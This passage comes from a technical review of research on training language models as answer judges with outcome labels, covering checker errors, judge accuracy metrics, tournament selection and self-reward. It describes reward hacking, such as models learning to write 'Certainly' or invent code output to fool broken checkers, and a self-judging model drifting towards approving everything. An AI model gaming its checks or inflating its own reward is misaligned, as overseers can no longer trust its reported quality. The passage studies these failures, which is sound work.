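| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last row shows why a judge might hedge. A judge that can't tell the programs apart could guess, giving 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other. Without the threshold, it would earn 0.9 half the time and 0.1 half the time, averaging 0.5. Hedging earns the same 0.5 without the risk. With the threshold, guessing earns 0.45 on average and hedging earns nothing, so the judge earns more by committing to an answer.

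A drawback of committing is that the scores no longer show the judge's confidence. If the judge estimates a 60% chance that a program is correct, the score with the highest average reward is 1, not 0.6. This holds with or without the threshold, because the reward falls linearly with the distance between the score and the label.

All these experiments still use a checker to determine what is correct. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) warns that without one, a model that rewards its own answers can drift towards approving everything.

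### When the checker is wrong

Checkers make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the rewards used for RLVR. Programs that compare mathematical answers rarely accept a wrong one, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of the correct ones. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. The most common causes were differences in language, formatting or notation.

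Unit tests more often err by accepting bad code. For MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the original tests passed 15.3% of sampled programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set also had errors.

Tests can also be too strict. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, points out that the MBPP prompts omit the function name that the tests expect, so a correct function with a different name can fail. With 128 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 12.45% of the problems at least once. In a separate run with the names supplied, that figure was 79.38%.

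When a label is wrong, judge training rewards the wrong verdict. Suppose program C fails on negative numbers, but its tests don't include any, so it is labeled correct. A judge that finds the bug and rejects the program gets a reward of 0, while a judge that misses the bug gets 1. The judge learns to predict what the tests will accept, including buggy programs.

How much harm an error does depends on its pattern. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is really correct, and *systematic* if it also depends on something else about the problem or the answer, such as its format. For random errors, Gupta and Joshi summarise the strength of the training signal as

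J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the model learns about 70% as fast as with a perfect checker. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, training makes it worse. In one study, reversing the rewards for 40% of the training questions made J 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still went from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. With rewards reversed for half the questions, it didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed length or a penalty for drifting from the original model.

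Systematic errors can be far more damaging. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with deliberately broken checkers. One checker accepted any output that contained the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but their accuracy levelled off lower than with a correct checker. Another checker accepted any output that contained "python", and the models began to write code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi give the results as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the correct checker.

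Rejecting correct answers did less harm in the same experiments. When the checker rejected answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and later reached about the same accuracy. The checker's error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly, since training could collapse completely even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion across the studies they reviewed. The greatest danger comes from wrong answers that the checker accepts and the model can learn to produce.

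One possible reason some of these errors spread is that training on one problem changes the model's answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. When it accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, 2.5% of the rewarded answers were wrong after training, down from 12.8% before. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, 16% were wrong after training, although this varied widely between runs. The difference arises because the problems share parameters, so rejecting a wrong answer on one problem makes it less likely on the others, and accepting it makes it more likely.

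These experiments trained generators, which can learn to produce answers that fool the checker. A judge that reads fixed candidates can't do this, but it can learn the checker's bias. If the checker rejects every answer written as a fraction, the judge earns more reward by rejecting fractions. When a generator and a judge are trained together, the generator can learn to exploit the checker while the judge learns to approve the resulting answers, so both rewards reinforce the same errors.

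Judge training may tolerate random label errors better. One outcome label determines the rewards for all eight judgments of a candidate, so a wrong label reverses the rewards for the whole group. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 percentage points, while reversing them for 10% of individual outputs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Those results come from generation training, so they are only indirect evidence about judge training.

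The remedy depends on the error. If the matching program is too strict, a small model can review the answers it rejects. One such method raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made training steps about 6% longer. If the tests are too weak, it helps to find out which ones matter most. In one set of programming tasks, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded code. Li and colleagues suggest starting with wrong answers that the model already gives on many problems. In their small experiment, final accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points between two repairs that removed the same number of errors.

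### Replacing the checker with a model

Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, measured how much training can suffer when a strong model predicts which code is correct instead of running tests. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct to write programs, not to judge them, using labels for individual functions as well as for the whole program. In one version, the function labels came from running unit tests. In the other, GPT-5.4 mini read each function and its tests and predicted whether it would pass. The other training settings were the same.

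With the predicted labels, the share of problems solved fell from 12.8% to 9.5% on BigCodeBench Hard (a relative drop of 25.8%) and from 12.7% to 11.2% on LiveCodeBench (11.8%). The absolute drops are small, at 3.3 and 1.5 percentage points, and scores on easier benchmarks changed little. But on both hard benchmarks, the model did worse than when it trained without function labels, which gave scores of 11.5% and 11.6%.

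The cause seems to be that GPT-5.4 mini is strongly biased towards rejecting code. It agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the functions that failed but on only 52.2% of those that passed. Overall agreement was 73.2% in a sample with about equal numbers of each. In the training data, however, passing functions outnumbered failing ones by about 2.5 to 1. If the agreement rates were the same there, more than a third of the predicted labels would disagree with the tests, and most of the errors would penalise working code.

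Another model may instead be biased toward approving wrong answers. Fetanat used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge programs from a model that, for unknown reasons, had started to write invalid Python in about two thirds of its answers. The judge approved 60.56% of the invalid answers, even though it could see a reference solution. Almost all of them had a closing bracket with no matching opening one, which is easy to overlook but stops the program from running. None of the 70,239 invalid answers in the study passed the execution tests. Python's syntax check catches this kind of error without running the program, so it can screen answers even when no tests exist.

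## Does it make models better judges?

Training a model on outcome labels to judge answers usually makes it a better judge than an untrained model. The untrained model is easy to beat, because small models often can't judge answers at all before training. A model that has had the same amount of training in solving problems is harder to beat, since learning to solve problems might also improve its judging.

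### Judge training against practice at solving

Chen and colleagues compared all three kinds of model. They trained one copy of each model to generate solutions and another only to judge them, for 1,000 steps each. The models then judged solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a separate reasoning model. The table gives the share of verdicts that were right.

| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
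|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Judge training helped at every size, by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. Generation training barely changed the smallest model, made the middle one worse and improved the largest by 4.4 points. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, judge training finished only 0.7 points ahead of generation training. A gap that small could easily be chance, and judge training had also sampled about twice as many outputs.

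The models were trained to judge only their own answers, so these results also show that the skill transfers to another model's solutions.

Chen and colleagues balanced their training batches, but they don't give the share of correct solutions in this test set, and accuracy is hard to interpret without it. If 65% of the solutions were correct, a judge that accepted everything would score 65%, which is better than the trained 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The untrained version of that judge scored below 50%, so a constant verdict would have beaten it whatever the balance was, because either "always correct" or "always incorrect" must score at least 50%.

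A judge's accuracy can also change just because it becomes more or less lenient. Suppose 70% of the solutions are correct. A judge that accepts half of all solutions at random scores 50%, but one that accepts 80% at random scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, though it is no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. This probably didn't happen here, because balanced training doesn't reward a judge for favouring one verdict, and a judge that accepts half of everything at random scores 50% on any test set. Separate error rates for correct and incorrect solutions would have shown whether it did.

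### Does practice at solving teach judging?

One way to judge an answer is to solve the problem again and compare the two answers, so a better solver should also be a better judge.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) looked for this link in nine models built from Qwen3-4B-Base, none of which had any judge training. One had only supervised training. After supervised training, five had 400 steps of generation training in a single area each: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following or the use of software tools. Two were made by combining those five specialists, each by a different method. The last had 1,000 steps of generation training on all five areas together.

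Each of the nine models judged its own outputs in two tests. In one, it saw only the final answer. In the other, it saw only the reasoning and judged whether it was sufficient to support a correct answer. Models with higher average solving scores tended to be better at judging final answers (r = 0.63) but worse at judging reasoning (r = −0.53).

Nine models are too few to establish either correlation. With nine independent points, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to pass the usual 5% test of significance, and these points aren't independent, since the models share a starting model and two are blends of five others. The negative correlation also depends heavily on the model trained on everything at once, which averaged 58.1% when judging reasoning, compared with 77% to 91% for the other eight. Leaving it out and recalculating from the published scores shrinks the correlation to about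 −0.35. Formatting might explain some of that model's low score, because the scoring program counted any verdict it couldn't read as a rejection.

The positive correlation has a different problem, because these models judged their own answers and better solvers had more correct ones to judge. A model that accepts all its answers gets a judging score equal to the share that are correct, so that score rises whenever its solving improves. The next table compares four of the specialists with the supervised model they started from, in the area each trained on.

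| Training area and benchmark | Own answers correct | Right verdicts, final answer only | Right verdicts, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 56.0% → 77.7% | 72.9% → 81.2% | 91.8% → 93.8% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9% → 65.0% | 84.4% → 87.5% | 95.7% → 94.2% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7% → 53.8% | 48.3% → 59.1% | 73.4% → 78.5% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 79.5% → 90.9% | 81.6% → 87.4% | 72.3% → 61.6% |

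After generation training, the model scored higher at judging final answers in all four areas, but this is weak evidence that it became a better judge. In mathematics, accepting every answer would have scored about 56% before training and 78% after it, because more of the answers were correct. The model's lead over that strategy fell from 17 points to less than 4. In instruction following, the trained model did worse than if it had accepted every answer. Its judging didn't necessarily get worse, because generation training may remove the obvious mistakes first and leave the ones that are hard to spot.

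The drop from 72.3% to 61.6% also means less than it seems to, because a judge that sees only the reasoning can't check whether the output follows certain instructions. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points, the reasoning may contain a plan to write three, but only the output shows whether there are three.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by having every judge assess the same answers, taken from three other models. They tested 11 existing models on 21 tasks, including mathematics, specialised knowledge and writing. Models with higher overall scores for solving the tasks also had higher overall scores for judging. They then asked whether a judge is more likely to be right about an answer when it can solve that question itself.

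They recorded three yes-or-no facts for each judgment. G is whether the judge solved the question, J is whether its verdict was right, and A is whether the answer it judged was correct. A has to be controlled for, because easy questions get correct answers from everyone, and most judges are lenient and so do well on correct answers. The *partial correlation* between G and J removes the part that A accounts for:

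r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

Suppose solving correlates with judging at 0.5 and with A at 0.5, and judging correlates with A at 0.6. The partial correlation between solving and judging, controlling for A, is then (0.5 − 0.3)/0.69, or about 0.29. Much of the apparent link between them therefore came from the answers.

Of the 33 partial correlations, one for each of 11 judges on each of three main datasets, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. These numbers may understate the link a little, because a correlation between two yes-or-no variables can only reach 1 if both are "yes" equally often. But the judges clearly didn't make full use of their ability to solve the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, even Llama 3.1 405B often approved a wrong answer to a question it had solved correctly. Averaged over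 the datasets, the share of answers a judge called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

Lin and colleagues strengthened the link by showing the judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, which left 22 of the 33 above 0.5. But a judge that relies on its own answer also goes wrong when that answer is wrong, so a stronger link doesn't necessarily mean better judging. On MMLU-Pro, the reference improved verdicts only for judges that could solve more than about half of the questions.

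All of these results compare models that differ in many ways. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison using Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a 30-billion-parameter model. The model repairs bugs in real software projects by writing a *patch*, a proposed change to the code. To judge a patch, it writes a test for the bug, and its verdict depends on whether the patch passes. This still counts as judging here because the model doesn't see the project's hidden tests and its own test can be wrong.

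Mohsin and colleagues first trained a model with supervised learning on records of earlier repair attempts. They then trained that model further with reinforcement learning, in two versions that used the same bugs and the same number of updates and attempts. One version rewarded only correct patches, while the other also rewarded tests that distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones. All the models then judged the same set of patches.

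| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.0% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| Supervised training | 73.0% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| Then rewarded for patches only | 78.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| Then rewarded for patches and tests | 87.4% | 80.0% | 83.7% |

The last column is *balanced accuracy*. A constant verdict always scores 50% on it, however many of the patches are correct, so it avoids the problem with the test set in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Rewarding the model only for correct patches raised balanced accuracy by 3.5 points, and adding the reward for tests brought the total gain to 11.2. Practice at solving therefore accounted for a bit less than a third of the improvement. Because the more successful version used both rewards, the experiment shows what a judging reward adds to practice at solving, but not what training on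 judging alone would have achieved.

Training a model to solve problems seems to improve its judging somewhat, but not reliably. It helped Mohsin and colleagues' model and the largest of Chen and colleagues' three models, but not the two smaller ones. This may be because solving a problem again is a good way to judge an answer only if the model can usually solve the problem. When a model with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters disagrees with an answer, it is often wrong itself.

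### Judging programs without running them

Crupi and colleagues trained code judges that give their verdict in a single token. The study had no model trained only to solve coding tasks, so these judges can be compared only with untrained ones. The test set contained 5,641 programs for 145 tasks that were not in the training data, and about 70% of the programs were wrong.

Plain accuracy would flatter a judge that rejects everything, but Crupi and colleagues measured agreement with the tests by *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

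κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of verdicts that are right, and c is the share that would be right if the judge accepted the same fraction of answers but picked them at random. κ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that rejects everything. For example, the untrained Qwen2.5 Coder 3B accepted 36% of the wrong programs and rejected 22% of the right ones, and about 68% of its verdicts were right. It accepted just under half of all programs. Random verdicts at that rate would be right 51% of the time, so κ is (0.68 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or 0.35.

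The table shows the change with training. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published κ scores and error counts, assuming exactly 70% of the programs were wrong.

| Judge | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 36% → ≈13% | 22% → ≈29% | 0.35 → 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 48% → 8% | ≈27% → ≈50% | 0.20 → 0.46 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% → 15% | ≈7% → ≈36% | 0.10 → 0.49 |
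| GPT-4.1-mini, untrained | 23% | 16% | 0.54 |

All three small judges became much stricter. Llama-3.2 3B now catches nearly every wrong program, but it also rejects about half of the right ones. Its overall accuracy rose from about 58% to 79%, while its balanced accuracy rose only from about 62% to 71%. The judge got better at telling right programs from wrong ones, but more than half of the rise in overall accuracy came from rejecting more programs in a test set where most were wrong.

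Qwen2.5 Coder 3B is the best of the small judges. After training, it slightly outscored GPT-4.1-mini, a much larger commercial model not trained for this task. The two are about equal by kappa, but GPT-4.1-mini accepts more wrong programs and rejects fewer right ones.

Before training, the smallest judge, Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B, gave almost the same verdict for every program, so its κ was 0. Training raised it to 0.45. Much of that gain must have come from learning to do the task at all. Explaining the task better in the prompt might not have been enough, since showing the untrained models one right and one wrong program as examples made no real difference.

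Two of the researchers also inspected 223 of the 528 wrong programs that the best judge had accepted. In 60% of those, the judge had overlooked an error in the algorithm. Another 11% lacked a check for missing values, and 6% assigned a wrong value to a variable. Errors in an algorithm often show up only when someone traces the program on a particular input, such as the list of negative numbers that breaks program C, and a judge that has to answer in one token can't write out that trace.

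Withholding low-confidence verdicts can make the remaining ones more reliable. When Llama-3.2 3B gave a verdict only if its confidence was at least 90%, more than 80% of its acceptances and about 90% of its rejections were right, but it gave no verdict on a quarter of the programs. At the same threshold, the better Qwen judge withheld a verdict on only 7%.

### How far the skill travels

Crupi and colleagues tested their judges on new tasks, but the programs came from the same five models that had written the training programs. A judge could do well by learning those models' typical mistakes. Mohsin and colleagues tested this more directly by changing where the mistakes came from.

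Their training needed a large supply of wrong patches, so they made them by damaging the model's own. Some of the damage followed fixed rules, such as shifting a boundary or changing a value. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, supplied subtler changes. The project's real tests then confirmed which variants were wrong, and failed patches from the model's other attempts at the same bug joined the set. The judging part of the reward was

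share of wrong patches caught + 0.5 if the test caught them all − a penalty for misjudging the model's own patch

The penalty was 0.5 for accepting a wrong patch and 0.25 for rejecting a right one. If a test catches six of eight wrong patches and judges the model's own patch correctly, it earns 0.75. If it catches all eight, it earns 1.5.

After training, the judges had to reject wrong patches from four sources. The patches were the same for every judge.

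| Source of the wrong patches | Untrained | Supervised training | Plus reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage by the rules used in training | 72% | 80% | 91% |
| Damage by other rules | 64% | 73% | 84% |
| Damage by a model not used in training | 58% | 68% | 79% |
| Real mistakes by other systems | 51% | 62% | 74% |

The trained judge's rejection rate falls from 91% to 74% as the errors become less like the ones it practised on. The untrained model's rate (first column) falls by 21 points, more than the trained judge's 17, although it had practised on none of these errors. The more likely explanation is therefore that real mistakes are harder to catch than artificial damage. Mohsin and colleagues instead attribute the trained judge's drop to the distance from the training data rather than to harder errors.

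If so, the skill transferred well to the real mistakes. The trained judge beat the untrained one by 19 points on the familiar errors and by 23 on the real mistakes. It still accepted 76% to 80% of the correct patches in each case, so it didn't gain this lead by rejecting everything.

The variety of errors in training seems to matter. When Mohsin and colleagues used only rule-based damage, the model learned to write tests that caught all the wrong patches for every training bug, but those tests caught only 66% of fresh damage created after they were written. Training with the stronger model's changes was harder. The tests caught all the wrong patches for only 88% of the training bugs, but they caught 85% of the fresh damage. A judge trained on easy wrong answers can therefore do well in training when it has mostly learned to recognise easy errors.

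The judge also improved on other collections of bugs. On SWE-PolyBench, the supervised model accepted 18.1% of wrong patches, while the model trained with reinforcement learning accepted 11.3%. The share fell from 20.9% to 12.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 21.1% to 11.1% on DeepSWE, although the model didn't fully solve any DeepSWE task before or after training. The standard for a correct patch was looser on DeepSWE, since a patch only had to pass the tests for the bug itself. Even so, it seems a model can get better at judging work on problems it can't solve.

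Part of the improvement was again basic. The typical test went from having no *assertions* before reinforcement learning to having 11 afterwards. Assertions are statements that compare a program's actual result with the expected one, and a test without them can fail only if the program crashes.

Many of the patches that a better judge accepts can still be wrong. On the held-out bugs, only 41.7% of the patches that the trained judge accepted were right, up from 26.8% after supervised training. The judge rejected 87.4% of wrong patches and accepted 80% of right ones, but most of the patches it accepted would still be wrong if only about one patch in ten was right. Out of 1,000 patches, it would then accept 80 of the 100 right ones and about 113 of the 900 wrong ones.

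The judge still tends to reject correct patches, and the reward design seems to be part of the reason. In the main experiment, each assertion received extra credit for catching wrong patches but no penalty for rejecting correct ones. When Mohsin and colleagues added that penalty, the judge accepted 84% of correct patches, up from 78%, without rejecting fewer wrong ones.

### Judging its own answers

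Models tend to be lenient when judging their own wrong answers, as *Verification Mirage* found with medical images. Training on outcome labels could weaken this bias, since a judge gets no reward for approving its own mistakes.

Testing whether training makes a judge less lenient toward its own answers would require measuring how often it accepts its own wrong answers and equally difficult wrong answers by other models, before and after training. Chen and colleagues come fairly close to this. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, judge-only training clearly improved judging of its own answers, while generation training did not. Judging of DeepSeek's solutions improved too. But accuracy can rise on both kinds of answer while the gap between them stays the same or grows. The model's own answers also changed during training, so its judging was tested on different answers before and after. And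 the DeepSeek model is itself built on a Qwen model, so it is related to the judges.

The results for code judges don't settle the question either. Two of the models that Crupi and colleagues trained as judges had also written some of the programs, but the error rates combine the programs of all five writers, so they don't measure how accurately either model judged its own.

How well a model judges its own answers probably depends on how it checks them. If it solves the problem again, it will tend to repeat its mistake, get the same wrong answer and approve it. Giving it its earlier answer as a reference, as Lin and colleagues did, would then be useless, because the reference would be the same as the answer under review. A judge that looks for a specific error, such as a missing divisor or a list that breaks the program, has a better chance of catching the mistake. Practice at solving problems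 mostly strengthens the first approach. That fits the mathematics specialist in *To Mix or To Merge*, which had become much better at solving but, when it saw only its own final answers, judged them hardly better than if it had approved them all.

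## How is a trained judge used to choose or reward answers?

A judge that makes many mistakes can still improve the answers a user gets. Suppose 40% of a generator's candidates are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Picking at random from those 50 gives a right answer 64% of the time, up from 40% without the judge, with no change to the generator.

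This kind of gain isn't transfer, though it's easy to confuse the two, partly because of the terminology. Singh and colleagues, for example, call the accuracy of the one program that their judge picks out of 16 "Pass@1". Rewarding the generator with a judge's verdicts can raise the generator's first-attempt accuracy, but that isn't transfer either.

### Why more samples stop helping

Suppose the user in the example gets a random candidate whenever the judge rejects them all. The user then gets a right answer 40% of the time with one candidate, 52% with two, 61% with four, and nearly 64% with eight. More samples can't raise this above 64%, because they make it more likely that the judge accepts something but don't make an accepted candidate more likely to be right.

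A second judgment can make an accepted candidate more likely to be right if its mistakes differ from those of the first. The odds that a candidate is right start at 40 to 60, or 2:3. The first acceptance multiplies them by 80/30, the ratio of the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong candidates, which gives 16:9, or a 64% probability. If the second judgment errs independently, its acceptance multiplies the odds by 8/3 again and raises the probability to 83%. The probability stays at 64% if the second judgment repeats every mistake of the first.

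When the same model generates and judges answers, it tends to make the same mistakes in both roles. Even with a hundred samples, most may give the same wrong answer, which the judge accepts. If the highest-scoring answer wins, extra samples can make the final answer worse, because each one is another chance to produce a wrong answer that the judge scores above the right one.

Mohsin and colleagues found that a model not trained as a judge gained little from rereading its own work. After Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct submitted a patch, they told it to assume the patch was wrong and audit it, up to three times. Between 78% and 85% of these audits changed no code. The model fixed 184 of 500 bugs with audits and 189 in a single attempt without them, and the audits more than quadrupled the number of steps.

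Another procedure, which ran the model's own test once with the patch and once without it, helped more. A test that passes both times doesn't detect the bug, so the patch got no credit for passing it. A search guided by these results fixed 264 of the 500 bugs, while a baseline with eight samples per bug fixed 234 and took about twice as many steps. Without the run on the unpatched code, the search fixed 237.

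### Swapping judges and generators

To find out how much a trained judge contributes, Mohsin and colleagues combined the untrained and fully trained versions of this model in both roles. The table gives the share of bugs fixed, out of 270 kept out of training.

| | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 31.9% | 36.5% |
| Trained generator | 38.5% | 43.0% |

The trained judge adds 4.6 points with the untrained generator and 4.5 with the trained one. The two improvements add up, although the uncertainty is too wide to rule out an interaction of about 2.5 points in either direction. About 40% of the total 11.1-point gain therefore comes from better judging when the system runs, and none of that is transfer. The generator's share could include some transfer, but the generator was also rewarded for correct patches and trained to imitate earlier repairs, so this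 experiment can't separate these effects.

It isn't clear what the judge was choosing between, because 31.9% and 43.0% are also the scores for a single attempt, where there is only one patch. The judge may work inside the attempt, since a failed test can lead the model to revise its patch, but Mohsin and colleagues describe the judge as changing which patch the system returns. They state that the budget was the same in all four cases.

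A separate test, in which the model wrote eight patches per bug, is easier to interpret. The untrained model wrote at least one correct patch for 46.7% of the bugs and, using its own judgments, picked a correct one for 33.5%, hardly better than the 31.9% it fixed with a single attempt. After training, the model wrote a correct patch for 60.7% of the bugs and picked one for 50.5%. The untrained model had picked a correct patch for 72% of the bugs where it had written one. At that rate, the trained model would have fixed 43.5% of the bugs. By this estimate, about 10 points of the 17-point gain came from having more correct patches to choose from, and 7 came from choosing better.

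### Choosing by tournament

Singh and colleagues argue that a judge chooses better when it compares candidates two at a time. They first tested this with models that judged their own answers without being trained to judge. Their pointwise judge scores each candidate from 1 to 10, and the candidate with the highest score is chosen. This judge gives top scores too often. On one programming problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of its 16 programs a 10, although only four were correct. The program it chose was too slow for large inputs.

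Comparing every pair among 16 programs would take 120 judgments, so the researchers run a tournament with at most 48. In each match, the judge reads two programs and scores both. A clear win counts for more than a narrow one. If the scores are rᵢ and rⱼ, the match has the weight wᵢⱼ = |rᵢ − rⱼ|/9, with a small minimum so that near-ties still count. The standing of program i is its weighted share of wins,

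μᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼvᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. A program that wins one match 9 to 2 and loses another 6 to 7 has weights of 7/9 and 1/9, so its standing is 0.875 even though it won only half its matches.

The tournament first gives every program a minimum number of matches, then pairs programs with similar standings, as Swiss-system chess tournaments do, because a match between the best and worst programs seldom changes which program ranks first. GPT-OSS-20B solved 76.3% of 131 programming problems with this pairing and 72.5% with random pairing, a difference of five problems.

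The tournament's advantage over pointwise scoring was larger. On CodeContests, a set of 165 programming problems, the tournament raised the accuracy of the chosen program from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It also helped with patches for real software, where the judge saw only the bug report and the patches. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 bugs. The first patch was right for 26.3% of the bugs, the one chosen by pointwise scoring for 28.3%, and the one chosen by the pairwise tournament for 33.3%.

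Some of the tournament's advantage could come from extra judging, since 16 programs need only 16 pointwise scores. But with 64 model calls in total for each method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached about 45% on the code benchmarks by tournament and about 33% by pointwise scoring, though a pairwise call takes more compute because the judge reads two programs at once. Singh and colleagues also trained a model to both write and judge programs. After selection, the version trained to judge pairs had better programs than the version trained to judge single programs, though it also had better programs to choose from.

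In mathematics, answers can also be chosen by majority vote, which takes much less compute than a judge. Suppose five of eight samples say that 60 has 10 divisors and three say 12, which is correct. The vote returns 10. If only answers the judge accepts are counted, and it accepts all three 12s but only one of the 10s, the vote returns 12. Besides the small gain on MATH500 from using the judge's verdicts in the vote, Chen and colleagues report a gain of 3.4 points on AIME 2025, which is about one of the competition's 30 problems.

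### Feedback instead of a choice

A judge can also give the generator feedback on what is wrong so that it can try again. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* repeats this for up to 20 rounds, stopping when the judge accepts a solution. Training the judge on outcome labels alone helped only marginally here, because the labels show whether a solution is wrong but not where the error is, which the generator needs for its next attempt.

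The researchers use the same model as both judge and teacher. The teacher sees the reference solution, because comparing an attempt with the reference makes the flaw easier to find. The judge writes feedback without the reference, and the update moves its probabilities at each step towards the teacher's. A second term in the training objective rewards correct verdicts.

With Qwen3-8B as both generator and judge, the trained judge raised final accuracy from 20.6% to 27.4% on mathematics problems that the generator solved less than a fifth of the time. On problems the generator had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, accuracy reached 5.5%, roughly double the result with the untrained judge. The gain was much larger on hard science questions, where accuracy was about 11% without a judge or with the untrained one, and 42.4% with the trained one. This is higher than the 23.6% that Qwen3-235B-A22B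 reached in a single attempt, although running Qwen3-8B in a loop of many rounds uses far more computation than running it once.

A judge's feedback can be useful in ways that the accuracy of its verdicts doesn't measure. To test the feedback separately, the researchers replaced the judge's verdicts with the correct ones and varied only the text of the feedback. On the easier of the two groups of mathematics problems, feedback from the untrained judge raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a message saying only that the solution seemed wrong. Feedback from the trained judge raised it by another 3.2 points.

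They then trained the generator inside the loop, keeping the judge frozen and still using the checker to decide the reward. The generator had already been trained on generation until it stopped improving, and more of that training did not help. Training in the loop raised its first-attempt accuracy, tested without the judge, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier group and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder one.

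The generator practised revising its answers after criticism, while the judge was trained in a separate copy of the model, so this gain isn't transfer from judging to generating, though it resembles it. Most of the gain also didn't depend on the trained judge. With both groups of problems combined, this training raised first-attempt accuracy from 23.7% to 31.2%, and accuracy still reached 29.8% when the generator wrote its own feedback instead. The trained judge made a larger difference after 20 rounds of feedback, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

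### When the model's own verdicts are the reward

In that experiment, a checker still set the rewards. *Soft-SVeRL* tests using the model's own verdicts instead. The task is following instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Another model turns each prompt into a checklist. The judge then answers yes or no for each item, and the basic reward is the share of items that get a yes.

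Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, initially scored 73.9% on IFEval, a test that uses a program to check whether responses follow the instructions in 541 prompts. When the same model wrote and judged the responses, and training updated both roles together, the score fell to 55.1% by step 400. The judge had become increasingly likely to answer yes, so the measured reward rose while the responses got worse.

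The reward function explains why this is tempting. Take the generator and judge from the start of this section. The judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so the average reward is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5

If the generator improves until 60% of its answers are right, the average reward rises to 0.6, and even a perfect generator would raise it only to 0.8. But if the judge accepts everything, the average reward is 1, even if the answers don't change. Maximizing the average reward therefore doesn't favour better answers over a more lenient judge. When the judge is separate and fixed, an update can change only how often the model gives each answer, but when the generator and judge share parameters, it can also change how much reward each answer gets.

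Shared mistakes make the problem worse, because training makes the responses that the judge overrates more common.

Freezing the judge prevents the model from raising its reward by changing how it judges, but it doesn't make the judge better. When the starting model served as the fixed judge, the trained model scored 73.8% after 200 steps, the same as before training. With GPT-OSS-20B as the fixed judge and the same checklists, it scored 82.4%.

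Using a frozen copy as the judge can also make the generator worse. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical questions with different judges. With Qwen3 8B as the judge, scores ended up lower than before training. Gemma 4 26B was among the best judges to train with, even though the two models had agreed with much stronger judges about equally well (both had an F1 score, a common measure of agreement, of about 0.76). Plesner and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they measured agreement on a fixed set of responses. A generator's responses change during training, possibly towards ones that the judge overrates.

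### Keeping self-reward stable

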